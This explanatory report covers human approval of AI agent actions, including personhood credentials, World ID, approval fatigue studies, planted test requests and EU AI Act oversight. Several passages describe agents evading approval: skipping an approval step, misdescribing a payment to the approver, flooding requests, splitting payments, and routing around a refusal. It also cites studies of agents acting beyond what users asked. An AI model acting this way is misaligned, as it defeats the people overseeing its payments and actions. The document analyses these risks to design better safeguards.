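Adler and colleagues took up personhood credentials because AI agents were getting better at passing for people online. By their definition, an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. Tobin South, a co-author, said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the office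 that issues American driving licences.

### Four ways to issue one credential per person

| Method | What limits people to one | How somebody might get two | Who may miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | The scan must not match anyone already enrolled | Tampering with the scanner | People who can't reach a scanner or won't give a scan |
| State document | The state gives each person one number or passport | Holding papers from two countries, or forging them | People without papers |
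| In-person gathering | Nobody can be in two places at once | Bribing an organiser to add a false attendee | People who can't travel there safely |
| Vouching | Members confirm that they know the applicant | Asking separate groups of friends | People with few connections |

State documents are the easiest basis for proof of personhood because governments have already enrolled people. Some passports and identity cards contain a chip with signed data that a phone can read. Where there is no chip, the applicant often sends a photograph of the document, which AI can fake. Vouching is good evidence that somebody exists, but Adler and colleagues say it is weak evidence that they haven't enrolled before.

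Iris scanning works for nearly everyone, but the issuer has a harder task than a phone does. A phone compares Dana's face with one or two stored templates, whereas the issuer has to compare her iris with everybody's. If each comparison gives a false match with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance that she wrongly appears to have enrolled already is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

for $N$ existing members. With 18 million members and a false match rate of one in a million, which is roughly what Apple claims for Face ID, the system would wrongly refuse almost every new applicant. To keep wrongful refusals below 1%, the rate would have to be below about one in 1.8 billion.

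Qureshi (2023) reports in *Ethereum Creator Vitalik Buterin Raises Eyebrows Over WorldCoin's Proof-of-Personhood* that Buterin suggested a combination of methods might work best. An issuer could, for instance, accept people through vouching and use a biometric to look for duplicates, though some people choose vouching because they don't want to give a biometric.

### Hiding the person while catching a repeat

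Suppose the issuer publishes a list of public keys, one for each person it has enrolled. Dana could prove that she is on the list by signing something with her private key, but the signature would reveal which public key is hers, and services could use that key to track her across sites. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it convinces the service that a statement is true, in this case that Dana is on the list, without revealing anything else.

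A toy example shows how this can work. Everyone agrees to use the numbers 23 and 2. Dana's private key is 7, and her public key is $2^7 \bmod 23 = 13$. She proves that she knows the 7 as follows:

1. She picks a random number, say 5, and sends $2^5 \bmod 23 = 9$.
2. The service sends a random challenge, say 3.
3. She sends $(5 + 3 \times 7) \bmod 11 = 4$. (The 11 appears because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system.)
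4. The service checks that $2^4$ and $9 \times 13^3$ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 16.

Her random 5 keeps her answer from revealing the 7. Someone who doesn't know the 7 can pass only by guessing the challenge before step 1, then choosing an answer and working backwards to an opening number that fits.

Dana can use this trick to hide which key on a list is hers. Suppose the list contains her key and a colleague's. She picks a number for her colleague's key in advance, which lets her fake that proof by working backwards. She then starts a proof for each key, and the service sends a single challenge, which she can choose how to split into two numbers that add up to it. One is the number she picked for her colleague's key, and the remainder is the number for her own. She couldn't have predicted that remainder, so she needs her private key to answer. The service receives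 two valid proofs and can't tell which one she faked.

Systems with millions of members use more compact proofs, but these still prove that the sender knows the private key for one of the keys on the list.

To expose repeat use, Dana also sends a code called a nullifier, which she computes from her private key and the service's name. Suppose the first service's name converts to the number 3. Her code there is $3^7 \bmod 23 = 2$. At another service, whose name converts to 4, her code is $4^7 \bmod 23 = 8$. The proof also shows that she computed the code correctly, so she can't invent one. If she tries to open a second account with the first service, she has to send 2 again, and the service refuses. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out her private key from the codes or tell that the codes belong to the same person.

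The proof can also cover a fresh challenge and the digest of a payment. Like a signature, it then shows that somebody on the list, or something with their key, answered this request.

### When an approval gate needs different people

Uniqueness matters when two people must approve a payment and the service doesn't know who they are. In an online group whose members know one another only by their keys, for example, two keys could belong to one person. The service can ask each approver for a code computed from their credential and the payment number. If the codes differ, they came from different credentials. Both requests must use the same number, because otherwise one person could approve twice with the same credential and the codes would still differ.

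Two credentials may still belong to one person if the service accepts several issuers. If it accepts $k$ issuers and each person can get one credential from each, the service needs

$$(n - 1)k + 1$$

different codes to be sure that at least $n$ people took part. With three issuers, a rule requiring two people would need four codes. It would be simpler to insist that all approvals of a payment use credentials from the same issuer.

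A service can also use the codes to limit how many requests each person can approve or how many agents they can register. For example, it could compute the codes from the date and let each person approve 20 requests a day.

Dana's firm has neither problem. It needs Dana specifically, but any member of a personhood scheme can prove that they are a unique human. The firm could watch her enrol and write down her code, but then she would no longer be anonymous to the firm, and a passkey registered in person would work just as well. The firm can enforce a two-person rule the same way, by registering two employees' phones at the office.

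A personhood credential also gets less informative with age. If an issuer scanned Dana's iris last year, the scan is evidence that she was there then, but a valid proof today shows only that somebody or something used her key. Adler and colleagues therefore require credentials to expire or the issuer to recheck the holder periodically, but even a monthly check can't show who was holding the phone at 14:02 today.

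### World ID and the human behind the agent

The largest proof-of-personhood scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A device called the Orb, about the size of a football, scans a person's irises, and the person then keeps a credential called a World ID in a phone app. Adler and colleagues note that World announced in July 2024 that it had reached 6 million sign-ups. By March 2026 it had 18 million, according to *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026). As of October 2026, people in 17 countries could enrol with an identity document instead of an iris scan, according to Breckenridge and colleagues.

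Also in March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets a person register one or more agents under their World ID. According to the documentation of Browserbase, a company that rents web browsers to agents, the owner visits an Orb once and then, in a single step, records the address of the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a public registry on World's blockchain. From then on, the agent signs a message with the wallet's key before each browser session, from which Browserbase concludes that "a real human is behind this agent".

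That fairly describes what the registration shows, provided the owner hasn't sold the wallet. But the registration doesn't show that the owner knows what the agent is doing, and the owner could be asleep while the agent signs.

AgentKit is useful for counting the people behind agents. Snow cites Moltbook, a social network for agents, where 1.6 million agents registered within days and nobody could tell how many people were behind them. AgentKit could reveal if a thousand of those agents belonged to one person. World demonstrated this use by selling 500 "Human in the Loop" hats reserved for people with a World ID. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that agents found the shop, applied the discount and completed the orders.

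World's AgentKit lets merchants confirm that a human is behind a purchase "without constant approval prompts", according to Gadget Review's *World Wants to Verify You're Human Behind Your AI Shopping Agent*. The article quotes World's product chief, Tiago Sada, as saying that the World ID badge shows that someone is "a real and a unique human". Neither description mentions the human agreeing to a particular transaction, so a merchant that treated the badge as evidence of consent would be assuming more than World claims.

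### World's approval package

World has a separate tool for approvals. Worldcoin's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for this software package, says that an agent can pause until a "real, verified human" approves an action. In its example, an agent books flights:

1. The developer's instructions tell the agent to request approval before any booking.
2. The agent calls an approval tool, and its task pauses.
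3. The user's web page opens a World ID request, and the user completes it.
4. The package checks the resulting proof with World's server and returns it to the agent.
5. The agent books the flight.

The first step relies on the agent following instructions. The documentation describes no separate check when the agent books, so an agent that ignored its instructions could apparently skip the approval. A developer could prevent this by making the booking tool require the proof.

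The proof covers only a short piece of text called the action string. By default, this is just an identifier for the agent's approval request and doesn't include the flight or the price. A developer can instead compute the string from the content of the request, but in the documentation's sample code that content is a summary the agent writes. The agent could therefore describe a 90-euro flight, obtain the proof and then book a 900-euro flight.

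Breckenridge and colleagues consider the display the package's biggest weakness. The World app shows the user a description that the agent wrote, and the proof doesn't cover that description. Only the agent's own platform shows the action itself. They report that an unreleased version of the package replaces the proof with an ordinary World ID login, which doesn't show the action either.

The evidence that a person responded is also weak, since confirmation is usually a tap on the screen. The app can compare a live selfie with the image from enrolment, but the platform decides whether to ask for this check, and the proof doesn't record whether it was done. A service can also require an integrity bundle, in which a key in the phone's secure hardware signs the request. This shows that the request reached a genuine app on a genuine phone, but not who tapped.

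A draft change to World's protocol, WIP-106, would make the hardware key also sign whether a biometric check happened. If a service required both this and the integrity bundle, Breckenridge and colleagues would rate the app as giving their strong guarantee, which holds even when the owner wants the agent to approve for her. The rating would apply only to actions registered with World, and it resolves uncertainty about what the app displays in World's favor. The approval package doesn't require developers to register their action strings, so the package wouldn't automatically qualify.

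World describes its own security more confidently. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that Zoom and several financial firms are adopting World ID, and quotes Sada as saying that "Everything is open source and auditable." Breckenridge and colleagues, however, describe the app as closed-source. They had to rely on World's documentation, developer tools and public simulator, so they may have missed protections in the app, and outsiders can't easily check whether they did.

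On Zoom, the user's phone camera takes a new picture, and the app compares it with the record from the Orb. This is much better evidence of who is there than a credential alone, and an approval gate could require the same check. The gate would still need to tie the picture to one payment and show that payment on a screen the agent can't change.

Other developers have used World's tools in ways that move further from approving single actions. ClawHub's *World AgentKit-backed HITL approvals for OpenClaw protected tools* describes a plug-in for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. The plug-in can pause a tool until the user provides a World proof, but it also lets one proof cover repeated approvals for an entire session or agent. Unlike the grants in ASU, which fix the recipient, a session-wide permission may leave the agent free to choose what it does.

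### Lent phones, rented credentials and hired approvers

Suppose Dana goes on holiday and leaves her phone and PIN with an assistant, who approves payments for a week. Nobody has attacked the system, and every proof is valid. A fingerprint check on every approval would prevent this, unless the assistant's fingerprint is also enrolled.

People also sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering online accounts was worth $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year as of 2022. They also note that criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their own passports. In May 2023, cryptocurrency news sites reported a black market in China for World IDs that people in other countries had obtained by having their eyes scanned.

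A seller can keep the credential and sell only its use. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people prove their personhood to a service and then hand the account over to an AI. They compare this to the existing trade in CAPTCHAs, in which bots send puzzles to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. In an approval farm, the agent would similarly forward a request to a worker in another country, who would tap to approve it, and the service would receive fresh evidence from a real person.

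Limiting each person to one credential makes this more expensive, but mainly for attackers who need many. Suppose renting a credential costs 50 euros. An attacker who wants 10,000 false votes in an online poll has to find 10,000 people and pay 500,000 euros, while one who wants a single false approval of a 48,000-euro payment pays 50 euros if the gate accepts any verified human. A gate that accepts only Dana is much safer because the attacker has to corrupt one particular person, who could lose their job for it.

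Short expiry times also raise the price, because the seller has to keep coming back to renew the credential. A reliable way to cancel lost credentials raises it too, because a buyer can't count on keeping a credential for long if the seller can report it stolen and get a replacement. But the replacement has a new key and therefore new codes, so someone a service has suspended could use the same procedure to return unrecognized. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. An issuer can avoid it by keeping some link between a person's old and new credentials, but this reduces the person's privacy.

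Software or machines can replace hired workers in some cases. Software on the phone can produce World's default screen tap, while pressing the button on a hardware wallet takes a motor. Fooling a fingerprint sensor takes a copy of a finger. A willing owner can make a much better copy than a thief can, because she can press her finger into the mould as often as necessary and test the result on her own phone. Laboratory spoof acceptance rates don't measure how often an owner would eventually succeed.

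The proof also doesn't show whether Dana was coerced. A firm can give her a second PIN that appears to work but raises an alarm, though this depends on the attacker not knowing about it. The firm can also delay large payments until she and a colleague have both left the building, which helps only if the attacker can't wait.

### Complete Knowledge

Renting a credential to a stranger is risky for both sides. The buyer may pay and find that the seller has used or cancelled the credential, while the seller risks the buyer using it for something worse than they agreed.

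Secure hardware can remove the need for trust between buyer and seller. The seller generates the key inside a protected program that never reveals it to anyone. The program lets the buyer use the key for one purpose, such as voting in a particular election, and lets the seller use it for everything else. Cryptographers call such a key encumbered. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) studies this danger in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, and presents a working system for buying votes with encumbered keys.

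*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence in which a service requires proof that somebody has seen the whole private key, or could have seen it. The protected program can't provide this proof without giving up its guarantee, because a seller who has seen the key can use it however they like, and the buyer has to trust them not to misuse it.

A proof of complete knowledge helps against an anonymous market, but not against a buyer who trusts the seller or can punish them. It also doesn't stop the seller from giving the buyer a copy of the key. Somebody who wants their agent to approve payments can truthfully prove complete knowledge and then paste the key into the agent's chat.

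For an approval gate, this conflicts with the strong guarantee that Breckenridge and colleagues describe. Their design requires a key that Dana can't extract, so that she can't give it to the agent, while Complete Knowledge requires one that she can extract, so that she can't rent it out under conditions that hardware enforces. The two papers, both co-written by the cryptographer Ari Juels, address different threats, but a service can't require both properties of the same key. For approving payments, a key that nobody can extract is usually the better choice, since Dana is more likely to hand her key to her own agent than to auction it.

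Neither kind of key helps if Dana agrees to approve whatever the agent asks. Whether she approves a payment after considering it carefully or because the agent pays her 5 euros per tap, the service receives exactly the same messages, so any rule that accepts the first approval must accept the second. Adding another fingerprint or face check doesn't change this, because she would pass it either way.

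Breckenridge and colleagues accept this result. In their model, a person who physically approves a message counts as a human in the loop, whatever her reasons. The service can still hold her responsible, but anonymous credentials weaken this deterrent because the service can suspend a credential but can't sue or dismiss somebody it can't identify.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of the issuer

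The main argument for personhood credentials is that they reveal less about people than the usual alternative, which is checking identity. A website can keep out bots by asking everybody for a passport, but it then has a record of who they are and what they did there. With a zero-knowledge proof, the site learns only that a visitor holds a credential and whether they have been there before.

The mathematics protects anonymity less than it appears to. If an issuer records that Dana enrolled at 14:02 and a new key joined the public list at 14:02, the issuer can tell which key is hers. A website can still recognise her through her browser. Anybody who obtains her private key can compute her code at every service and find all her accounts. An employer or a police officer who can force her to reveal the key can remove her anonymity completely, unless the key is stored in hardware that won't release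 it. According to Biometric Update, Buterin has since warned about privacy risks in systems that use zero-knowledge proofs to give each person one identity.

Who is excluded depends on the method used to prove personhood. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Iris scans could reach many of them, but only where there are scanners. South points out that travelling to an enrolment centre can be dangerous in some countries. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its opponents, and readers might then dismiss their posts as the work of bots.

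An issuer could also create credentials for a thousand people who don't exist, and services would have trouble noticing because the proofs hide whose credentials they are. A single global issuer would have this power over every service that relied on it, and anyone it refused would have no other issuer to turn to. World's record shows that these worries are practical. Snow reports that at least ten countries have banned or investigated it over privacy and data concerns, and it recruited many early users in poorer countries by offering them cryptocurrency for their scans.

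Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and a service can stop accepting one that cheats. However, this means each person can hold several credentials. This is a minor problem for a free trial or an online poll, where three accounts per person do much less harm than ten thousand, but a serious one for a rule that two different people must approve a payment, since one person could give both approvals.

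(The paper has connections to World that a reader should know about. Several authors, including two of the three corresponding authors, worked at OpenAI, and the authors thank an employee of World's developer for explaining how such systems work. They say that the paper doesn't endorse World or any other system.)

A public service that rations approvals among strangers may accept these drawbacks, particularly if it would otherwise have to collect passports. It should still offer another way to register, such as showing a document at a counter, for people who can't or won't get a credential. Staff at the counter must also enforce the limit of one account per person, or anyone who wants a second account will get it there.

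## Whether the approver exercised judgement

Dana's phone shows her fortieth approval request of the day. The details are correct, the challenge is fresh, and she uses her own finger on the sensor, but she approves the payment without reading the request. The service verifies her signature and pays, just as it would if she had spent a minute comparing the account number with the supplier's contract.

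More cryptography wouldn't show whether Dana exercised judgement, because a signature can cover only data that reaches the phone, and her attention isn't part of that data. A fingerprint sensor measures her finger, and a face check can at most detect that her eyes are open.

There is also a more basic difficulty. To say that Dana judged a payment is to say that she would have refused it if it had been wrong. Her approval of a correct payment can't show this, because she would have approved it either way. Her judgement becomes visible only over many requests, some of them bad. Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests she refuses and $f$ the share of harmless ones. If she approves everything, both are 0. If she refuses everything, both are 1, and she is no more use as a check. Her approval multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by

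$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{harmless})} = \frac{1-h}{1-f}.$$

If an approver refuses 80% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, her approval cuts the odds that a request is harmful to about a fifth of what they were. If she refuses only 14% of the harmful ones, her approval cuts the odds by about a tenth, so it is almost no evidence that the request is harmless. One company found something close to the second case when it tested people on requests from its own agent.

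### Time, refusals and questions

A service can collect indirect evidence of attention, starting with how long Dana takes. If she approves a payment with a dozen fields half a second after it appears, she hasn't read it. But a long delay may mean that she left her desk, and if the service forces her to wait ten seconds, she can spend them looking away from the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment with four approval screens. People who saw a full log took longer than people who saw a summary of the consequences, but answered fewer comprehension questions correctly (76.7% against 81.7%).

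Refusals are hard to interpret. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect approver accepts 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that Dana failed to check. If her manager starts expecting refusals, she can reject a few harmless payments every week to look careful. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

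The service could also ask Dana a question about the payment before accepting her approval. In the four-screen experiment, the groups that answered more questions correctly also approved fewer malicious requests. But Dana can copy a payee's name from the screen without considering whether the firm owes that payee anything. A question about something that isn't on the screen, such as the order number on a paper delivery note, is harder to answer without thinking. If a copy of the note is in her mailbox, though, she can get the number from the agent.

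Even measuring the approver's gaze and pulse wouldn't prove that she exercised judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, pulse and clicks of 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code contained a defect that passed the study's hidden checks, so nothing warned the participants. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some misread the evidence in front of them. They did much better when the code visibly failed.

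### How people answer agents' requests

The best field data come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they weren't just agreeable people. (A plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.)

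To find out how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

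These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who had answered 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers to begin with, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. But the rate is so low that the true figure could be much higher and still show a problem.

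Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it is a poor way to supervise payments, because the money may be gone by the time Dana interrupts.

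Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that their approval rate for changes written by agents rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviewing experience. The changes didn't get smaller over that time. The reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything either, since approval of changes written by people fell. They may have become careless or learned which agents to trust, and the approval rate doesn't show which.

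Interviews suggest that at least some approvals are careless. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of human review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

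People without a software background aren't obviously worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action approved these seven 40% of the time, and averaged under eight seconds per decision. Some of those approvals may reflect a preference more than a lapse, since 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 35% let the assistant read their bank transactions.

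| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 86% |
| Yan, people asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Wauters's game | About a third | 34% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Half | 24–55%, depending on the screen |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the worst result comes from the experiment with the rarest bad requests. They are even rarer for Dana, who may go months without seeing one.

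She may also be losing the knowledge she needs to recognise it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems weakens the skills that oversight depends on. If the agent has prepared every invoice for two years, Dana may no longer remember what this supplier normally charges.

### Floods of requests

An agent can also keep requesting approval for an action that should be rejected. Attackers have done this with login prompts for years. In September 2022, someone who had obtained an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor eventually accepted one.

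The usual remedy for login prompts is number matching. The login page shows a two-digit number, and the user has to type it into the app on their phone. Someone who didn't start the login has no number to type, so a reflexive tap no longer lets the attacker in. Microsoft made this compulsory for push approvals in its Authenticator app in May 2023. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends it as a stopgap for organisations that can't yet use passkeys or another phishing-resistant method, because an attacker can still give the user the number over the phone or on a fake login page.

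Number matching is much less useful for an approval gate, because Dana's agent started the request and can show her the number on her computer. Typing it proves only that she can copy two digits. The service would do better to require the last four digits of the account number from the original invoice, so that she at least has to look at what she is supposed to check.

Kodathala and colleagues tested floods in simulation, with an approver who overlooked differences at rates they had assumed. Without limits on the number of requests, the agent always got its approval in the end. Their ASU service allows one open request per session and six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With such limits, the flood still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. This is less surprising than it sounds. An approver who wrongly accepts one request in five gives the agent a 49% chance of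 success over just three requests:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 \approx 49\%.$$

Most developers don't set even these limits. Kodathala and colleagues audited agent runtimes and could test seven of them for flooding. None of the seven limited the number of open requests, and in five, a single turn by the model produced 20 requests.

A refusal also has to remain in force. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route. A lockout prevents this, though an attacker who controls the agent could trigger lockouts to stop Dana's firm from paying anyone.

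### Asking less often

If approval prompts wear people out, the service could reserve them for important requests. Users seem to want to be asked more than once per task but not at every step. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked being asked only at the end of a task, but one would rather have done the job alone than check every step.

Suppose Dana's firm handles 50,000 requests a year, of which 50 are harmful. If the service asks her to approve every request, she faces about 227 each working day. At 33 seconds each, the median time for the best screen in the four-screen experiment, that would take her about two hours a day, so she will probably skim. If the service can instead select a tenth of the requests that includes most of the harmful ones, she has about 23 a day and has time to read them. The share of harmful requests caught in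 each case is an assumption.

| | Ask about everything | Ask about a selected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Requests Dana sees | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful requests she sees | 50 | 40 |
| Share of those she catches | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful requests caught | 15 | 32 |
| Harmful requests she approves | 35 | 8 |
| Harmful requests she never sees | 0 | 10 |

The selective policy more than doubles the number of harmful requests caught, even though ten run without anyone being asked. It beats asking about everything as long as Dana catches more than 37.5% of the 40 she sees, since $0.375 \times 40 = 15$. The benefit depends just as much on which requests are selected. If the selected tenth contained only 15 of the harmful requests, she would have to catch all of them to match the policy of asking about everything. An agent that learns the selection rule will also try to avoid triggering it, for instance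 by splitting a payment into smaller ones.

Kodathala and colleagues ran a similar comparison over sessions of ten tasks, with a simulated approver who became more likely to approve with every prompt. The attack succeeded in 35% of sessions when the service requested approval for every action and in 62% when it never requested approval. When it requested approval only for amounts and new payees, the attack succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer required approval. Kodathala and colleagues assumed the fatigue parameters, and different assumptions changed which policy came out best. Dana's firm therefore can't use the simulation to decide how often to request approval, but the results do show that a firm needs some idea of how quickly its own staff tire to choose a policy sensibly.

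In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts didn't make users more careful, although the selective policy depends on that effect. In a second group, a language model let eight of the 18 actions run and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven unauthorised ones. These users approved 46% of the unauthorised actions, slightly more than the users who were asked about everything. Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out that fewer prompts help over a working day.

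A third group set a standing rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: always allow, always ask or never allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the requests came. They then approved 67% of the unauthorised requests. All three groups reported a high sense of control, which suggests a firm shouldn't rely on asking its staff whether they feel in control.

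Designers choosing which actions need human approval should start with the irreversible ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, though a language model classified the actions and about half the activity was software engineering. The share would be far higher in a finance department.

### A second approver

Many firms require two people to approve large payments. If Dana and a colleague each wrongly approve 20% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, both approve only

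$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%.$$

Now suppose the colleague sees that Dana has approved, and half the time just follows her. The other half of the time he judges for himself. The pair then lets through

$$0.2 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 12\%,$$

three times as many. Each may also take less care because the other is there. If that raises both error rates to 30%, even two people who never copy each other let through 9%.

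Even without copying each other, two people who read the same misleading text will tend to make the same mistake, as Bybit's signers did, and some requests are harder to see through than others. Anthropic's experiment gives a rare measurement of how often mistakes coincide, with a person and a program as the two approvers. An automatic classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers and missed 116. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 13.6% of those 116, or 16, but they caught only 6. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, against 937 for the classifier alone.

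A firm can make its second approver more useful by hiding the first decision until both have answered, and by giving the two people different jobs. Dana could compare the payment with the contract while her colleague rings the supplier to confirm the account number. These checks take time, and each additional approver also blocks more genuine payments. If two independent approvers each wrongly refuse 5% of genuine payments, together they refuse nearly 10%.

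### Planted test requests

The firm can see Dana's judgement only if some requests are bad, so it can add bad ones itself. Airport scanners do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The firm would occasionally send Dana a request she should refuse, such as a payment to a familiar supplier with the wrong account number, and record what she does.

With one test in every 500 requests, she would see 100 a year. If she refused 80 of them, the firm could put her long-run catch rate for that kind of test between about 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. But that estimate takes a year to collect, and it can't show whether she read the payment at 14:02 today. It may also overstate how well she would do without the tests. If one in a thousand requests is a real harmful one, the tests triple the number of bad requests she sees, which could keep her more alert. That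 is a reason to keep running them even after the results look good.

Tests can also be gamed. Dana may learn that they always come on Monday mornings or always involve the same supplier. If the tests use only a few kinds of fake request, she will get good at spotting only those. The agent mustn't be able to recognise the tests either, or it could warn her and keep its own bad request for later.

Approving a test must also do no harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the screen showed dangerous text but a harmless command ran. Dana's case takes more care because her phone signs what it displays. If she fails a test by approving a payment to the wrong account, the firm holds her valid signature on that payment. The service has to mark the request as a test before sending it and never execute it, even after a backup is restored.

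If Dana loses her bonus for missing a test, her safest course is to refuse anything slightly unusual. The firm should therefore track how many genuine payments she refuses as well as how many tests she catches. If her catch rate falls, the firm should first take it as a sign that she has too many requests.

### Language models as approvers

The evidence so far suggests that language models catch more dangerous actions than people do when the information they are given is accurate. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. In August 2026 the company began making this automatic check, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers.

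The classifier's quick first pass clears or flags each command, erring on the side of flagging, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged ones. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

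Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions, and people who approve manually may be doing riskier work. The developer and blogger Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

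The larger problem for Dana's firm is that a model's approval is not human approval. If a payment rule requires the customer's own consent, or company policy requires a finance officer's, a classifier's approval doesn't meet the requirement even if the classifier is right 99% of the time, and nobody has taken responsibility for the payment. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit excludes model output from any approval stage reserved for a human, and in tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a model's advice couldn't satisfy such a stage.

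The service can still let a model screen requests before Dana sees them, either by refusing some or by choosing which ones reach her, as long as it never approves any in her place. The model then does the selecting in the earlier example, and the ten harmful requests that never reach Dana are the ones it misses. The firm could roughly estimate how many it misses by sending her a random sample of the requests it cleared. But Anthropic's testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had let through, so if Dana finds nothing harmful in the sample, she may simply have missed the same requests as the model.

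## Auditing a deployed approval gate

A year after Dana's firm installs its approval gate, an auditor has to decide whether the gate meets a rule that a human must approve certain payments. She saw none of the approvals, so she has to work from records, most of which come from the firm or the companies that sold it the gate. How much evidence she needs depends partly on what the rule requires.

### What the EU AI Act requires

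Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

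The article does not require anyone to approve each action in advance and doesn't mention signatures, devices or fingerprints. For some systems, a dashboard and a stop button might be enough. But a complete set of signed approvals wouldn't satisfy the article if the person signing had no way to understand what the system could get wrong. Article 26 also requires firms that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An auditor therefore needs training records and job descriptions as well as signatures.

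The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Recital 73, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It also says that automatic log entries for the two verifications could be sufficient. But a log entry wouldn't show whether the second person had already seen the first person's answer, so the auditor should look at the second person's screen.

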